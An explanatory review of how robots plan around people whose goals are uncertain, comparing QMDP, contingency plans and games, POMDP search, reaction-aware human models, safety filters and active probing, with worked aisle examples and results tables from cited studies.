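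In a shared gift-wrapping task, the person wrapped one box while the robot stamped another. People spent less time idle or in collision with the robot when it used QMDP than when it predicted their goal before acting. The results for total time were mixed, because the robot that predicted first could use a faster motion planner once it was sure of the goal.

Early help therefore seems most welcome when the task is tedious and the goals are hard to tell apart. But users also liked the 2026 joystick system by Fu and colleagues, which waited to help until it was fairly sure of the goal.

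### One beginning and several endings

A contingency plan has a shared first part and a separate continuation for each candidate intention. The robot carries out the first part while it is still uncertain, then follows the continuation that fits the person's apparent intention. In the aisle, the shared part might be a slow approach down the middle, followed by a pass on the right if the person wants A and on the left if they want B.

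*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026) plans this way for a car on a street where pedestrians may step into the road. The car plans five seconds ahead, and all its continuations must be identical for the first second. The software minimises the belief-weighted average cost of the continuations, but each continuation must keep the car clear of the pedestrians who cross in the case it covers, however unlikely that case is. The car therefore brakes less hard when pedestrians are unlikely to cross, but always keeps enough room to stop.

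If three pedestrians ahead each have a 15% chance of crossing, there is a 61% chance that nobody will. A car that plans for the worst case brakes hard for the nearest pedestrian. A car with a contingency plan slows gently and can still brake harder later.

If four pedestrians may each cross or stay, there are 16 possible combinations. The car only has to stop for the nearest person who crosses, so its plan needs just five continuations, one for each pedestrian and one for a clear road. Many problems can be simplified in a similar way, because combinations that require the same action can share a continuation.

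In simulation, Phiquepal and Toussaint compared this car with one that planned to stop for every pedestrian whose intention was uncertain, and with an ideal car that knew in advance who would cross. Each test covered 30 minutes of driving. The table gives average speeds in metres per second.

| Pedestrians per kilometre | Share who cross | Worst-case plan | Contingency plan | Intentions known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
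| 20 | 5% | 7.8 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 25% | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 80 | 1% | 5.0 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| 80 | 25% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The contingency plan helps most when crossing is rare, because a car that plans for the worst case then often brakes for people who stay on the pavement. With 80 pedestrians per kilometre and 1% crossing, the contingency plan lowered the average penalty, which combines lost speed with hard acceleration and braking, from 93.5 to 46.5. With 25% crossing, even a car that knows everyone's intention has to stop often, so there is less to gain.

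Each additional continuation brought a smaller gain. In the 1% test, two continuations already cut the cost to 53.2, and going from two to five doubled the planning time from about 10 to 20 milliseconds. Both times are well within the 100 milliseconds between plans. For a robot with one person in its way, a few continuations seem worth the extra planning time.

The simulated car received crossing probabilities from a simulated perception system, so the results don't establish how well the plan works when those probabilities are wrong. Like QMDP, the method assumes that the pedestrian's intention becomes clear at a fixed moment, here after one second. It also assumes that the car's movements don't affect the pedestrian's decision, although someone may well step out because the car has slowed.

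### Contingency games

In *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023) address both assumptions by letting the moment when the plan divides depend on the situation and by calculating the person's path together with the robot's. In mathematics, a "game" is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do.

Their main example is a car approaching a pedestrian in the middle of the road, who may be heading for the left or the right side. The software computes a pair of paths for each candidate intention, one for the car and one for the pedestrian. It looks for a set of paths that meets these conditions:

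1. The car's paths have the lowest average cost, weighted by its belief in each intention.
2. Each of the car's paths is safe if the matching intention is the true one.
3. The car's moves are identical in all its paths until the branching time, which is when the robot expects the intention to be clear.
4. Each version of the pedestrian takes the path that is best for their own intention, given the car's path in that case.

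The result is an equilibrium, in which neither the car nor any version of the pedestrian could do better by changing only their own path. In practice, the software accepts paths that no small change would improve. The car makes its first move, observes the pedestrian, updates its belief and solves the problem again.

### When the plan should branch

The branching time determines how cautious the plan is. At the earliest setting, the car's paths share no first move, so the car has to pick one path, usually the one for the most likely intention, and may collide with the pedestrian if the guess is wrong. At the latest setting, the paths never separate, so the car needs one path that suits both intentions for the whole five seconds. Since the pedestrian might block either side, the car brakes hard.

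Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time by simulating what the robot will observe. For each intention, they assume that the person follows the predicted path exactly and calculate when the robot's belief would first become nearly certain. Their estimate is the latest of these times. With two candidate intentions, the threshold for near certainty corresponds to a belief of about 96% in one of them.

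The same calculation works in the aisle. If the person wants A, one more step left is enough, raising the belief in A to 0.966. If they want B, they will step right, but their first steps only cancel out the earlier step to the left, so the belief in B passes 0.96 only after the fourth. The branching time is therefore four steps away, and watching until then and passing on the correct side costs 4 × 0.5 + 1 = 3. This is less than the cost of passing or waiting, so the robot watches for one step and plans again. If the person then steps left, the robot passes at a cost of 1.64, whereas a QMDP robot would still be watching.

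The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of the shopper. Real shoppers wander more than the model predicts, so the robot may become certain of their goal later than planned. If a shopper is walking to a shelf that isn't on the robot's list, the robot may never become certain and will keep postponing the branching time.

Peters and colleagues placed the pedestrian at 70 starting points to measure how the branching time affects a single plan. Plans that branched after five steps of 0.2 seconds had a lower average cost than plans that never branched. The gain was largest when the pedestrian started in the centre of the road. The pedestrian would have left the centre by the time the car arrived, whichever way they went, so the car had little reason to brake early.

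They then simulated full six-second encounters in which the car replanned at every step. In a second scenario, the car overtook a driver who might change lanes. They repeated both scenarios at five levels of human rationality, since a less rational person's intention takes longer to infer. The two planners that relied on a single prediction, one using the most likely intention and the other assuming that people would keep their current velocity, failed significantly more often than the rest. All the planners that considered both intentions failed in fewer than 1% of runs. One of these never branched, and it had a higher cost than the contingency game.

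A contingency game that always assumed the intention would be clear after one step was also safe, but it was less efficient than one that estimated the branching time. The early branching time did little harm to safety here, probably because the first move still had to suit both intentions and the car planned again 0.2 seconds later. A version given the true branching time did better still, so a more accurate estimate would be useful.

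These tests favoured the planner because the simulated people behaved according to its own model of the game, and their true intention was always one of the two it considered. The tests did not include people who don't adapt to the robot in the way the game predicts.

### Several people who become clear at different times

When two people are in its way, a robot may be able to infer the nearer person's intention long before the other's. A single branching time can't then suit both people. Branching when the first intention becomes clear makes the robot commit too early about the second person, while waiting for the second to become clear prevents it from using what it has already inferred about the first.

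*Cascaded consensus splitting for multi-branch contingency games* (Lechardoy, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) lets the plan branch once for each person. For two people with two intentions each, the four possible paths start together, separate into two pairs when the first person's intention becomes clear, and separate again when the second person's does. The software solves the four cases in parallel, then repeatedly adjusts the shared parts until they agree.

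The robot attempted each of 100 simulated crossings with one branching time and again with several. It succeeded if it passed both people in time without coming too close to either.

| | One branching time | Several branching times |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 66% | 94% |
| Average time to compute a plan | 1.72 s | 0.46 s |

In the 62 runs that both versions completed, the new version also reduced the cost by 15% and made the robot's movements smoother. However, the older version succeeded in four runs where the new one failed. Most of these failures happened when the two people were close together, which left the robot little time between encounters. In some, the robot slowed too much and got stuck. In others, the shared parts still differed too much when the planner reached its computing limit, and the robot came too close to someone.

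Planning speed remains a problem. The simulation advanced in steps of 0.2 seconds, so a robot that needed 0.46 seconds to plan would fall behind. In a larger demonstration with four other vehicles and 16 combinations of intentions, the typical planning time was 2.14 seconds. Peters and colleagues' solving method takes about eight times as long when the problem doubles in size. A robot in a busy shop would have to limit the game to the nearest one or two people.

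### Searching the full problem

The aisle problem is small enough to solve the full POMDP by hand. If the robot can watch as often as it likes at 0.5 a step, the best policy after the first left step is as follows:

- Watch. If the person steps left, pass on the right. If they step right, wait.
- If they go straight, watch again and apply the same rule.
- If they go straight a second time, watch once more. Pass on the right if they step left, and otherwise wait.

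This has an average cost of 2.82, only 0.12 less than watching once and then deciding. Looking further ahead helps little here because people rarely keep walking straight under the model. It would matter more if the evidence arrived slowly or if an early move could rule out a good option later.

Larger problems take too much computation to solve exactly, so practical planners sample a small number of possible futures and choose the best action they find in the time available.

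*Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, by Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), is a recent example. The task is to deliver something to a person who is walking through a crowd of up to 200 others in a 50 by 50 metre space. The robot keeps a separate belief about where each nearby person is going, with the four corners of the space as candidates. Twice a second, it plans as follows:

1. It takes the six people nearest to it.
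2. It draws 50 scenarios from its belief. Each scenario gives every one of the six a goal and some random variation in movement.
3. It builds a tree of its own possible actions and what it might observe after each, and follows the scenarios through the tree.
4. Where the tree ends, it uses a simple driving rule to estimate how the rest of the trip would go.
5. After half a second it stops and picks the first action with the best estimate, while it is still carrying out the previous one.

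Because the tree contains observations, the robot can plan to slow down, see which way someone turns and then choose a side. It doesn't have to assume, as QMDP and contingency plans do, that the uncertainty will disappear at a certain moment.

Gupta and colleagues compared three versions of the search to learn which actions it should include. One searched over steering and speed together. The other two first computed a path and then searched only over speed along it, which leaves fewer actions at each step and lets the search look further ahead. One of these aimed for where the target would be, and the other for its current position. They ran 500 trials of each version for every crowd size. The three versions performed about equally well with 50 people, but their performance differed greatly with 200.

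| Result with 200 people | Steering and speed together | Speed on a path to the target's predicted position | Speed on a path to the target's current position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 98% | 96% | 73% |
| Reached it without moving within 1 metre of anyone | 97% | 66% | 44% |

The first two versions reached the target almost equally often, but the one on a fixed path took 44% longer and came too close to someone in nearly a third of its trials. A robot that can only change speed has few ways to avoid a person who walks into its path. In this test, being able to step aside helped more than looking further ahead. This advantage remained when the robot had to estimate the target's position, although success fell to about 90%, 83% and 69%.

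These figures are better evidence of how well the robot steers than of how safe it would be around real crowds. Every simulated person walked in a straight line towards a corner at a constant speed, with small random changes in the length of each step, and ignored the robot and everyone else. The robot's planner had the positions of the four corners and used the same model of walking. The space had no walls or shelves, and a person who walked up to the robot while it stood still did not count against it.

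Gupta and colleagues also gave all three versions the same kind of tree search, so their results don't measure how much that search improves on a simpler rule. A builder could measure this by running QMDP or a short contingency plan in the same simulator with the same half-second time limit. In the aisle, the gap between a single careful look and the full solution was small. It may be larger in a crowd, where waiting for one person often puts the robot in another's way.

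## Planning for a person who reacts to the robot

Gupta and colleagues simulated a crowd in which everyone walked as if the robot weren't there. Real people slow down, step aside or hurry to get past first, depending on what they expect the robot to do. The robot has to predict a person's movement to choose its plan, but that movement depends partly on the plan it chooses.

The costs in the aisle have so far left out the robot's position. Suppose the robot is on the left-hand side, so a left step costs the person 3 more than before because it puts them in the robot's way. The robot assumes β = 2 and starts with equal belief in both shelves. The person then steps right. The robot's belief in shelf B rises to 98% if its model leaves out the added cost, but only to 88% if the model includes it, because someone who wants shelf A might also step right to let the robot past.

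A straight step, which used to favor neither shelf, also becomes evidence when the robot is on the left. It raises the belief in A to 88%, because someone who wants B has a clear path to the right and would probably take it.

### Three assumptions about the person

The robot can assume that the person ignores it, responds to it or reasons about its reasoning.

| Assumption | Example in the aisle | When it is good enough |
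|---|---|---|
| The person ignores the robot | They take their usual route to the shelf | The robot keeps well clear, or the person hasn't noticed it |
| The person responds to the robot | They step aside when it comes down the left | The two share a narrow space or a task, and the person can see what the robot is doing |
| The person reasons about the robot's reasoning | They step left early so that the robot will know they want A | The person wants the robot to understand them and has some idea of how it learns |

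The robot can use one forecast of the person's behavior for every plan it is considering if the person ignores it, but it needs a separate forecast for each plan if the person responds to it. If the person also reasons about the robot's reasoning, the robot has to track what the person thinks the robot believes, and the problem quickly becomes too large to solve exactly.

### Planning as if the person controlled the robot

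You, Thomas and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, break the circle by temporarily pretending that the person controls both agents. Their method needs a finite list of the person's possible objectives and a complete model of the task. It has five steps:

1. For each objective, assume that the person also controls the robot and sees whatever it sees. There is now only one planner, so standard software can estimate the value of each joint action, which is one action for the person combined with one for the robot.
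2. Convert these values into probabilities with the formula below, then add up the probabilities of all the joint actions that contain the same human action. From here on, the person no longer controls the robot.
3. Store the person's policy as a finite-state controller. This is a network of nodes, each with its own probabilities for the person's next action. That action and what the person observes afterwards determine the next node.
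4. Join the controllers for all the objectives into one. The robot's initial belief in each objective sets the probability that the person starts in that objective's part of the network.
5. Solve a POMDP in which the person's current node is part of the hidden state. The solution is the robot's policy.

The formula in step 2 is the noisy-rational model applied to joint actions:

P(joint action) ∝ exp(value of the joint action ÷ T)

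The temperature T is the reciprocal of β, so a higher T means more mistakes. At T = 0, the person chooses only among the best actions.

If someone in the aisle wants shelf A and we ignore straight steps, the best joint action is for the person to go left and the robot right. Swapping sides adds 2 to the cost, and choosing the same side adds 20. With T = 1, the person goes left 88% of the time and right 12%. The model therefore allows for the person making way without an explicit rule for it.

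You et al. tested the method on a repair task in a four-by-three grid. Two devices are broken, one in the top left corner and one in the top right. To repair either, the person must fetch a component from a toolbox, and then the person and the robot must perform the repair in the same cell. The robot can service a third device alone. The person prefers to start with either the left or the right device, and the robot initially gives each preference a probability of 0.5.

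With T = 0.3, the robot goes to the left device and waits while the person fetches a component. If the person then heads for the right device, the robot goes there instead. It services the third device while the person fetches another component.

The team tried three temperatures, first with simulated people and then with ten real people. Each real person played eight rounds with each robot on a computer and had 30 moves to finish a round.

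| T in the robot's model | Success with simulated people | Success with real people | Time to compute the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 16% | 2 minutes |
| 0.3 | 79% | 81% | 38 minutes |
| 0.5 | 87% | 75% | 108 minutes |

Real players often forgot to pick up a component and had to go back for it. The robot with T = 0 had no plan for this and got stuck, while the other two usually recovered. No player preferred the robot with T = 0.

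The simulated people came from the same procedure with T = 0.5, which favours the robot that also assumed T = 0.5. With only ten real players, the difference between 81% and 75% means little. The much larger gap between these robots and the one with T = 0 is good evidence that the robot must allow for the person's mistakes. This gap doesn't measure the benefit of modelling reactions, because all three robots assumed that the person takes the robot into account. A model of someone who ignores the robot would be of little use here, since nobody can repair a broken device alone.

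In another comparison, one robot followed a joint plan that assumed the person had agreed in advance to do their half. It never succeeded with the simulated people.

The method's main weakness is that the number of states grows with the square of the number of cells, and this grid had only twelve. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) instead uses level-k reasoning to handle the circular dependence between the person's plan and the robot's. It starts with a level-0 person, who plans without considering the robot, and computes the robot's best response to that person. It then computes the person's best response to that robot, and so on for a limited number of levels.

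### How willing people are to follow the robot

A person who responds to the robot may still refuse to do things its way. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) represent the person's willingness to adapt with a number α, the probability that the person switches to the robot's way of doing the task at the next step. They call their model the bounded-memory adaptation model because it assumes that people base this choice on only the last few steps.

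In the main task, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The robot prefers to face the door because its sensor then has a clear view. The table doesn't move if the two try to turn it in different directions. The robot first tries to turn the table its own way, which also tests how adaptable the person is, and gives in if the person seems unlikely to switch.

The robot considers five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If all five are equally likely, the chance that the person will switch at the next step is 50%. It falls to 25% if the person doesn't switch at the first opportunity, and to 17% if they don't switch at the second. Whether the robot should keep trying depends on how much better its own way is than the person's.

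Online participants did this task by clicking buttons and watching videos of the result. The team kept only people who initially preferred the other way of carrying the table, which left 69 in three groups. With the robot that estimated α, 57% switched to its way, compared with 26% of those who worked with a robot that had learned their preference in a training round. A third robot always insisted on its own way, and participants rated it as less trustworthy than the one that estimated α, a difference that was barely significant (p = 0.048). Participants' satisfaction did not differ significantly.

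It also matters how many past steps the robot assumes the person remembers. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed they remembered only one. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching choices at the same time, like pedestrians who step the same way to avoid each other. When the person went back to their original choice, the robot interpreted this as willingness to follow it, because it had just made that choice itself. The main experiment assumed a memory of three steps.

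The robot treats α as fixed, but later experiments in the same paper suggest that it depends on what people have learned about the robot. When 43 people repeated the table task, only 13% of those who had refused to switch the first time switched the second time, although they now trusted the robot more. Another 58 people carried the table and then had to get past the robot in a hallway. Of those who had refused to switch during the table task, 79% refused to give way in the hallway. Some said they expected the robot to give way because it had done so before. Half of those who had followed the robot during the table task also refused to give way in the hallway.

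If a robot regularly gives way, its customers may become less and less willing to give way themselves. A builder should track this over repeated visits, because the robot won't detect the change if it resets its belief about a customer at each encounter.

### Checking whether the person responds as expected

A robot that relies on people making room can hit someone who doesn't. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem for a robot car that merges with human traffic. The car has a safety filter, which takes over from the planner when a collision could become unavoidable. The filter guards against fewer of the other driver's possible actions when that driver behaves as the car's model predicts than when they don't.

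Their model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses a path expecting the other driver to adapt, and a follower chooses the best response to the leader's path. The robot doesn't know which role the other driver has taken, or how closely they follow the game. It therefore keeps a belief over six pairs, made up of two roles and three values of β (0.1, 1 and 20), and updates it as follows:

1. It compares the driver's recent movements with the predictions of each pair and applies Bayes' rule.
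2. It forecasts the driver's possible paths and discards those with a probability below 0.001.
3. It finds the most extreme steering, braking and acceleration in the remaining paths, and guards against everything within that range.

When a driver clearly yields, the robot predicts only a narrow range of paths. If neither role explains the driver's movements, the robot's belief shifts to β = 0.1, so it keeps almost every path in the prediction and the range widens towards everything the driver's car can physically do.

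The team simulated 20 merges at a roundabout for each of three types of driver. The table shows how often the safety filter took over (the override rate).

| Simulated driver | Filter that guards against everything | Filter that adapts to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the game | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows the game with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Keeps the same controls, as if distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 |

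There were no collisions with either filter. The results for changing lanes on a motorway had the same pattern.

Two further tests each removed one part of the model. When the filter inferred the driver's role but always relied on the game's predictions, the car collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs. When it inferred β but assumed that the driver ignored the robot, there were no collisions, but the override rate was 24.7 even with a driver who followed the game, slightly worse than when guarding against everything. The driver was making room for the robot, which this model did not predict, so β stayed low and the filter remained at its most cautious.

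These tests favour the method because the cooperative drivers followed the same game as the robot's model. The team also replayed 200 interactions between real drivers. The adaptive filter would have flagged fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case filter, but it was still stricter than the drivers. Recorded drivers can't react to a robot, so the replay doesn't test whether they would have made room for one.

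The filter also needs evidence before it can widen the range. If a driver yields for several seconds and then suddenly accelerates, the range may still be too narrow when the robot has to react.

### Acting so as to be understood

A person who wants help may choose an action partly because it makes their goal clear. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse when a robot can use this to identify the goal from a single action. They define four levels:

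- A person who acts as if alone.
- A literal robot, which assumes that the person acts as if alone.
- A person who chooses actions by anticipating how the literal robot will respond.
- A pragmatic robot, which assumes that the person anticipates in this way.

In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. They can build a low shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, with one at the side and one on top, added in either order. The person places a block at the side, and the robot has to decide where to put the last one.

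Someone who wants the low shape must place their block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape and doesn't think about the robot would do so half the time. If *b* is the literal robot's initial belief in the low shape, its belief after seeing a side block is:

new belief in the low shape = 2*b* ÷ (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 0.2, the new belief is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and builds the tall shape. Whenever *b* is below one third, a person who wants the low shape can't get it, no matter how rational the robot assumes they are.

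The pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have placed their block on top, because only the tall shape has a block there. A block placed at the side therefore indicates the low shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the low shape rises to 1 after a single side block, whatever it was before.

The result needs strong assumptions about both the person and the robot. The person must know the robot's initial belief, anticipate its response, and want to be understood rather than to deceive. The robot must interpret the action by the same convention the person uses. Each goal must also have its own best signal, and sending that signal must not make the task harder. The algorithm checks these last two conditions before it uses the method, and takes little computation.

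The assumption of near-perfect rationality matters most when a robot works around ordinary people. If *b* = 0.2, the robot's own β is 1 and one point is at stake for each block, the formulas give a 71% belief in the low shape when the person's β is 5. When the person's β is 2, that belief reaches only 42%, and the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape too.

Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that the literal robot is the safer choice when the designer doesn't know whether people are trying to signal. They prove that, when person and robot share the same payoff, a literal robot with a person who signals does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a person who doesn't. They first show that someone who adapts to the literal robot does at least as well with it as someone who doesn't. They then show that no robot does better than the literal one with a person who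 doesn't signal, because the literal robot's policy is the best response to that person.

The robots were also tested on data from 60 online participants who moved across a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. From each path, a robot had to work out which colours were safe. The pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot was with people who were. Even when people were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did no better than the literal one. Estimating how much each person was trying to teach didn't help either.

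In the block example, suppose 20% of people want the low shape and everyone is otherwise perfectly rational. The literal robot fails everyone who wants the low shape, so it succeeds with 80% of people whether or not they signal. The pragmatic robot succeeds with everyone who signals but with only 60% of those who don't, because it misreads a side block from someone who wants the tall shape. It does better on average than the literal robot only if more than half of people signal.

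Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic robot gives people more control even when its model of them is wrong. This is true in the example, where anyone can get the low shape by placing a block at the side. The argument is convincing when the user works with the robot every day and can learn its convention, but much less so when the user is a stranger in a shop. The 2026 paper supports the argument with proofs and calculations but does not test it on people.

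In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. One version of the learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew. When that estimate differed from what the learner actually knew, it pointed out the possibility that the teacher seemed to have overlooked. The 30 participants analysed chose significantly more informative cards with this version. The same version made hardly any difference with a simulated teacher that had no biases. Modelling the person's view of the robot therefore seems most useful when that view is wrong and the robot can say something to correct it.

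### Do people play equilibria?

Contingency games go further than most of these methods because they compute an equilibrium between the person and the robot. But people often don't play equilibria. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a game in which the best response to almost any number is to choose one less, and college students' choices differed significantly from the equilibrium. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) reviews similar findings, such as people thinking only a few steps ahead and giving up money for fairness. Nikolaidis and colleagues note that a person working with a robot is often unsure what it will do and has little time to respond.

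These are good reasons not to rely on an exact equilibrium, but they don't justify ignoring reactions. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) supports Trautman's view that a robot needs a model of cooperation to avoid freezing in a dense crowd. The override rates of Tian and colleagues show a milder version of this problem in traffic. In the aisle, a robot that leaves itself out of the model mistakes a person's step to the right to let it pass for a move toward shelf B.

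*Frozone* (2020) aims to reduce freezing without assuming that people cooperate, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. This approach suits places where people have room to spare, but in a narrow aisle the robot may have no path unless someone moves.

The best compromise for a shop robot is to include in its belief both a person who ignores it and one who responds to it. Suppose the person may be heading for shelf A or shelf B, which gives four hypotheses, all equally likely at the start. With the robot on the left, a step to the right gives almost no evidence about whether the person is responding, because someone heading for B would go that way regardless. A step to the left, into the robot's way, raises the robot's belief that the person is ignoring it to 98%. The person may have seen the robot and expect it to move, but in either case the robot should give way.

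## Acting or asking to learn the intention

A robot that doesn't know which shelf the person wants can keep watching, make a move that prompts a revealing response, or ask. Watching takes time, and the other two also require the person to respond.

### What the information is worth

The value of information is how much a better belief would lower the robot's expected cost, minus the cost of getting the information. After the person's first left step in the aisle, the robot's best immediate choice is to pass on the right, at an expected cost of 3.44. If the robot sees one more step before deciding, the expected cost falls by 1, to 2.44. Watching adds 0.5, so the value of the information is 0.5.

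A direct question could be worth more. If the person always answered truthfully and the robot always understood the answer, the robot could pass on the correct side at a cost of 1, saving 2.44 minus the cost of asking. But the robot could also keep watching, and the best policy for doing so has an average cost of 2.82, so asking is better only if the question costs less than 1.82.

Errors reduce the value of an answer. If the robot misheard one answer in 20, the expected cost after asking would be 1.62 instead of 1. It would pass on the right after hearing "shelf A", but it would wait after hearing "shelf B", because the person's earlier step to the left means there is still a 26% chance that they want A.

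A robot that is about to turn away before reaching the aisle has no reason to ask a shopper anything, because the answer wouldn't change what the robot does.

### Moving to get a clearer response

The robot learns little from watching when people with different intentions behave alike. Suppose the shopper is far from both shelves, so a straight step has no extra cost. A step towards the shelf they want has an extra cost of 1, and a step towards the other shelf has an extra cost of 2. The robot assumes β = 2 and gives each shelf a probability of 0.5. It can hang back, or it can move into the middle of the aisle, which adds 3 to the shopper's cost for a straight step.

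| Shopper's next step | Robot hangs back: wants A | Robot hangs back: wants B | Robot in the middle: wants A | Robot in the middle: wants B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |
| Straight | 86.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Right | 1.6% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 86.7% |

After one step, the robot's best guess about the shelf would be correct 55% of the time if it hung back and 87% of the time if it moved to the middle. If it then chose between passing and waiting, its expected cost would be 3.90 after hanging back and 3.28 after moving. Moving would therefore reduce the expected cost by about 0.63, before counting the robot's own effort.

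If the robot blocked the left-hand side instead, most shoppers would walk straight on regardless of which shelf they wanted, and the robot would still guess correctly only 55% of the time.

### Probing without a curiosity bonus

Control engineers use the term dual control for actions that serve the task and also reduce uncertainty. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, developed an implicit version for robot cars, in which the planner receives no separate reward for learning. It works as follows:

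1. Start a tree from the current positions and belief.
2. Sample a few possibilities for the driver's hidden traits and next action, and give each its own branch.
3. On each branch, use Bayes' rule to calculate what the robot would believe after seeing that action. The result depends on the robot's own move, because the driver responds to it.
4. Repeat from the end of each branch.
5. Choose the robot's moves throughout the tree to minimise the average task cost, weighted by the probability of each branch. Carry out the first move and plan again.

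Probing emerges from the last step because the robot can make different moves on different branches. A first move that separates the branches lets the robot choose later moves that suit the driver better, which improves its expected performance. If it couldn't use what it learned, it would have no reason to probe. A robot following an exact solution would therefore probe only as far as this helped its expected performance.

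The tree grows exponentially. If the person has three possible actions at each step, it has 9 endings after two steps and 729 after six, so Hu and Fisac stop the branching early. In their illustration, the tree branches for two steps and then continues each branch for four more without splitting it or using new observations to update the belief.

The robot can still use what it learned during the branching part in these later steps. But the plan ignores the value of evidence that would arrive after the branching part, so it underrates a slow probe, such as edging towards a driver who takes several seconds to react. With only a few samples at each split, the tree can also omit an unusual response.

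In one simulated test, the robot car had to overtake a driver without knowing which lane the driver preferred or how distracted they were. The car approached along the centre of the road, which made the driver's preference clearer. In another run, the driver was willing to make room, and the car overtook in 6 seconds. A planner that learned only passively was still behind the driver after 10 seconds.

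Hu and Fisac ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner. Planners that probed balanced safety and driving performance better than those that didn't. But they report only that the implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15%, and 15% would be far too high on a real road. The software penalised collisions instead of ruling them out.

Planning also took longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time step, at 0.48 seconds with one driver and 4.03 seconds with three people. The simulated drivers acted according to the same kind of game that the planner used to predict them, so the tests don't establish how real drivers would respond to a probe.

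### Adding a bonus for information

An explicit method gives the robot an extra reward for learning. Hu and Fisac compared their planner with one that received this reward for reducing entropy, a measure of how evenly the belief is spread over the possibilities. The second planner also had few collisions, but its driving cost was consistently higher, even after they tuned the size of the reward.

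A bonus rewards information whether or not the robot needs it. The robot will probe people who aren't in its way if the bonus is too large, and miss useful chances to learn if it is too small.

A bonus can also encourage dangerous moves. Chen and colleagues addressed this in their 2018 lane-change work with guided exploration, which reduces the bonus for moves that a careful driver rarely makes:

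adjusted bonus = weight × safety score × expected change in belief

The planner adds this bonus to the ordinary reward for making progress. The safety score depends on *n*, the number of times an expert made the move in a similar situation:

safety score = (0.05 + *n*) ÷ (5.05 + *n*)

A move the expert never made scores 1%, one made five times scores 50%, and one made 50 times scores 91%, so the score measures how familiar a move is. The expert was one of the experimenters, who was told to drive carefully. A safe move that the expert never needed gets almost no bonus. A dangerous move may still be chosen for its ordinary reward, because guidance doesn't forbid anything.

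The team ran 200 simulations in each of six driving situations. In the three situations where the cars had enough space or time for a safe probe, both exploring planners reached their goal significantly faster than a planner with no bonus. Fewer than 2% of those runs included a near miss, defined as coming within one second of a collision.

In the other three situations, the cars started close together and the robot was moving fast. The robot was quicker without guidance but had many near misses, while with guidance it usually waited and had significantly fewer. This is good evidence that the same probe can be useful in one situation and reckless in another. However, the simulated drivers came from the same model the planner used, so their reactions were easier to predict than a real driver's.

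### Steering people to where their goals show

In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) look for critical decision points, situations in which people with different goals would take different next actions.

To find them, the software compares the actions predicted under each pair of goals and adds up the differences. Each difference can be measured as half the sum of the absolute gaps between the two goals' action probabilities. For the distant shopper, this gives 0.10 when the robot hangs back and 0.75 when it stands in the middle.

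The predictions come from a policy bank, a collection of different ways to pursue each goal. For example, someone making a stew can fetch the vegetables in any order. The robot gives each way equal weight, so it doesn't mistake a different order for a different dish.

The cooking task is set in the same kind of kitchen as the team's 2025 study of people who change recipes, again with 30 possible meals. The policy bank contains 10,000 valid sequences of actions for each meal. A neural network trained on these sequences identified the meal correctly in 83.86% of the sequences held back for testing. At each turn, the robot plans as follows:

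1. It looks four moves ahead, alternating between its own actions and the person's. It considers the five most likely actions at each move, which gives up to 625 endings.
2. It scores each ending on how many meals the actions would suit and how much they would change its belief, with weights of 1 and 10.
3. It takes the first action on the path to the best ending, observes the person's reply and plans again.

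The robot tends to do jobs that many meals need, such as fetching water or a spoon. As these jobs run out, the person has to do something more specific to the meal they have in mind. If the ingredients so far suit a salad or a stew, the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients and leaves the next step to the person, who then puts the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

The team simulated every meal three times with each of four methods. Without any wasted actions, a meal took 18.7 steps on average.

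| Robot's method | Average extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steer towards decision points | 0.70 |
| Maximise information gain | 7.02 |
| Steer towards decision points but ignore earlier actions | 9.46 |
| Update the belief and help with the likeliest meal | 11.0 |

With the new method, the robot made its last wrong guess about halfway through the meal, earlier than with the other methods. Both parts of the score mattered. A robot that scored actions only on how widely useful they were wasted steps by putting off specific work, while one that scored only the change in belief was poor at identifying the meal.

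The same team tested the idea in a competitive game of hide-and-seek, in which the robot had to catch a hider following one of several secret routes. For each simulated environment, the policy bank contained six to eight routes learned from recorded runs. The software calculated the decision points for every map cell in advance.

The robot looks five moves ahead. It shows itself so that the hider flees towards a decision point, then moves out of sight and watches which way the hider goes when it resumes its route. In simulation, this strategy caught the hider sooner on average than wandering at random or approaching the hider whenever it was visible. This was true in all four environments, with 20 games per experiment and up to 100 steps per game.

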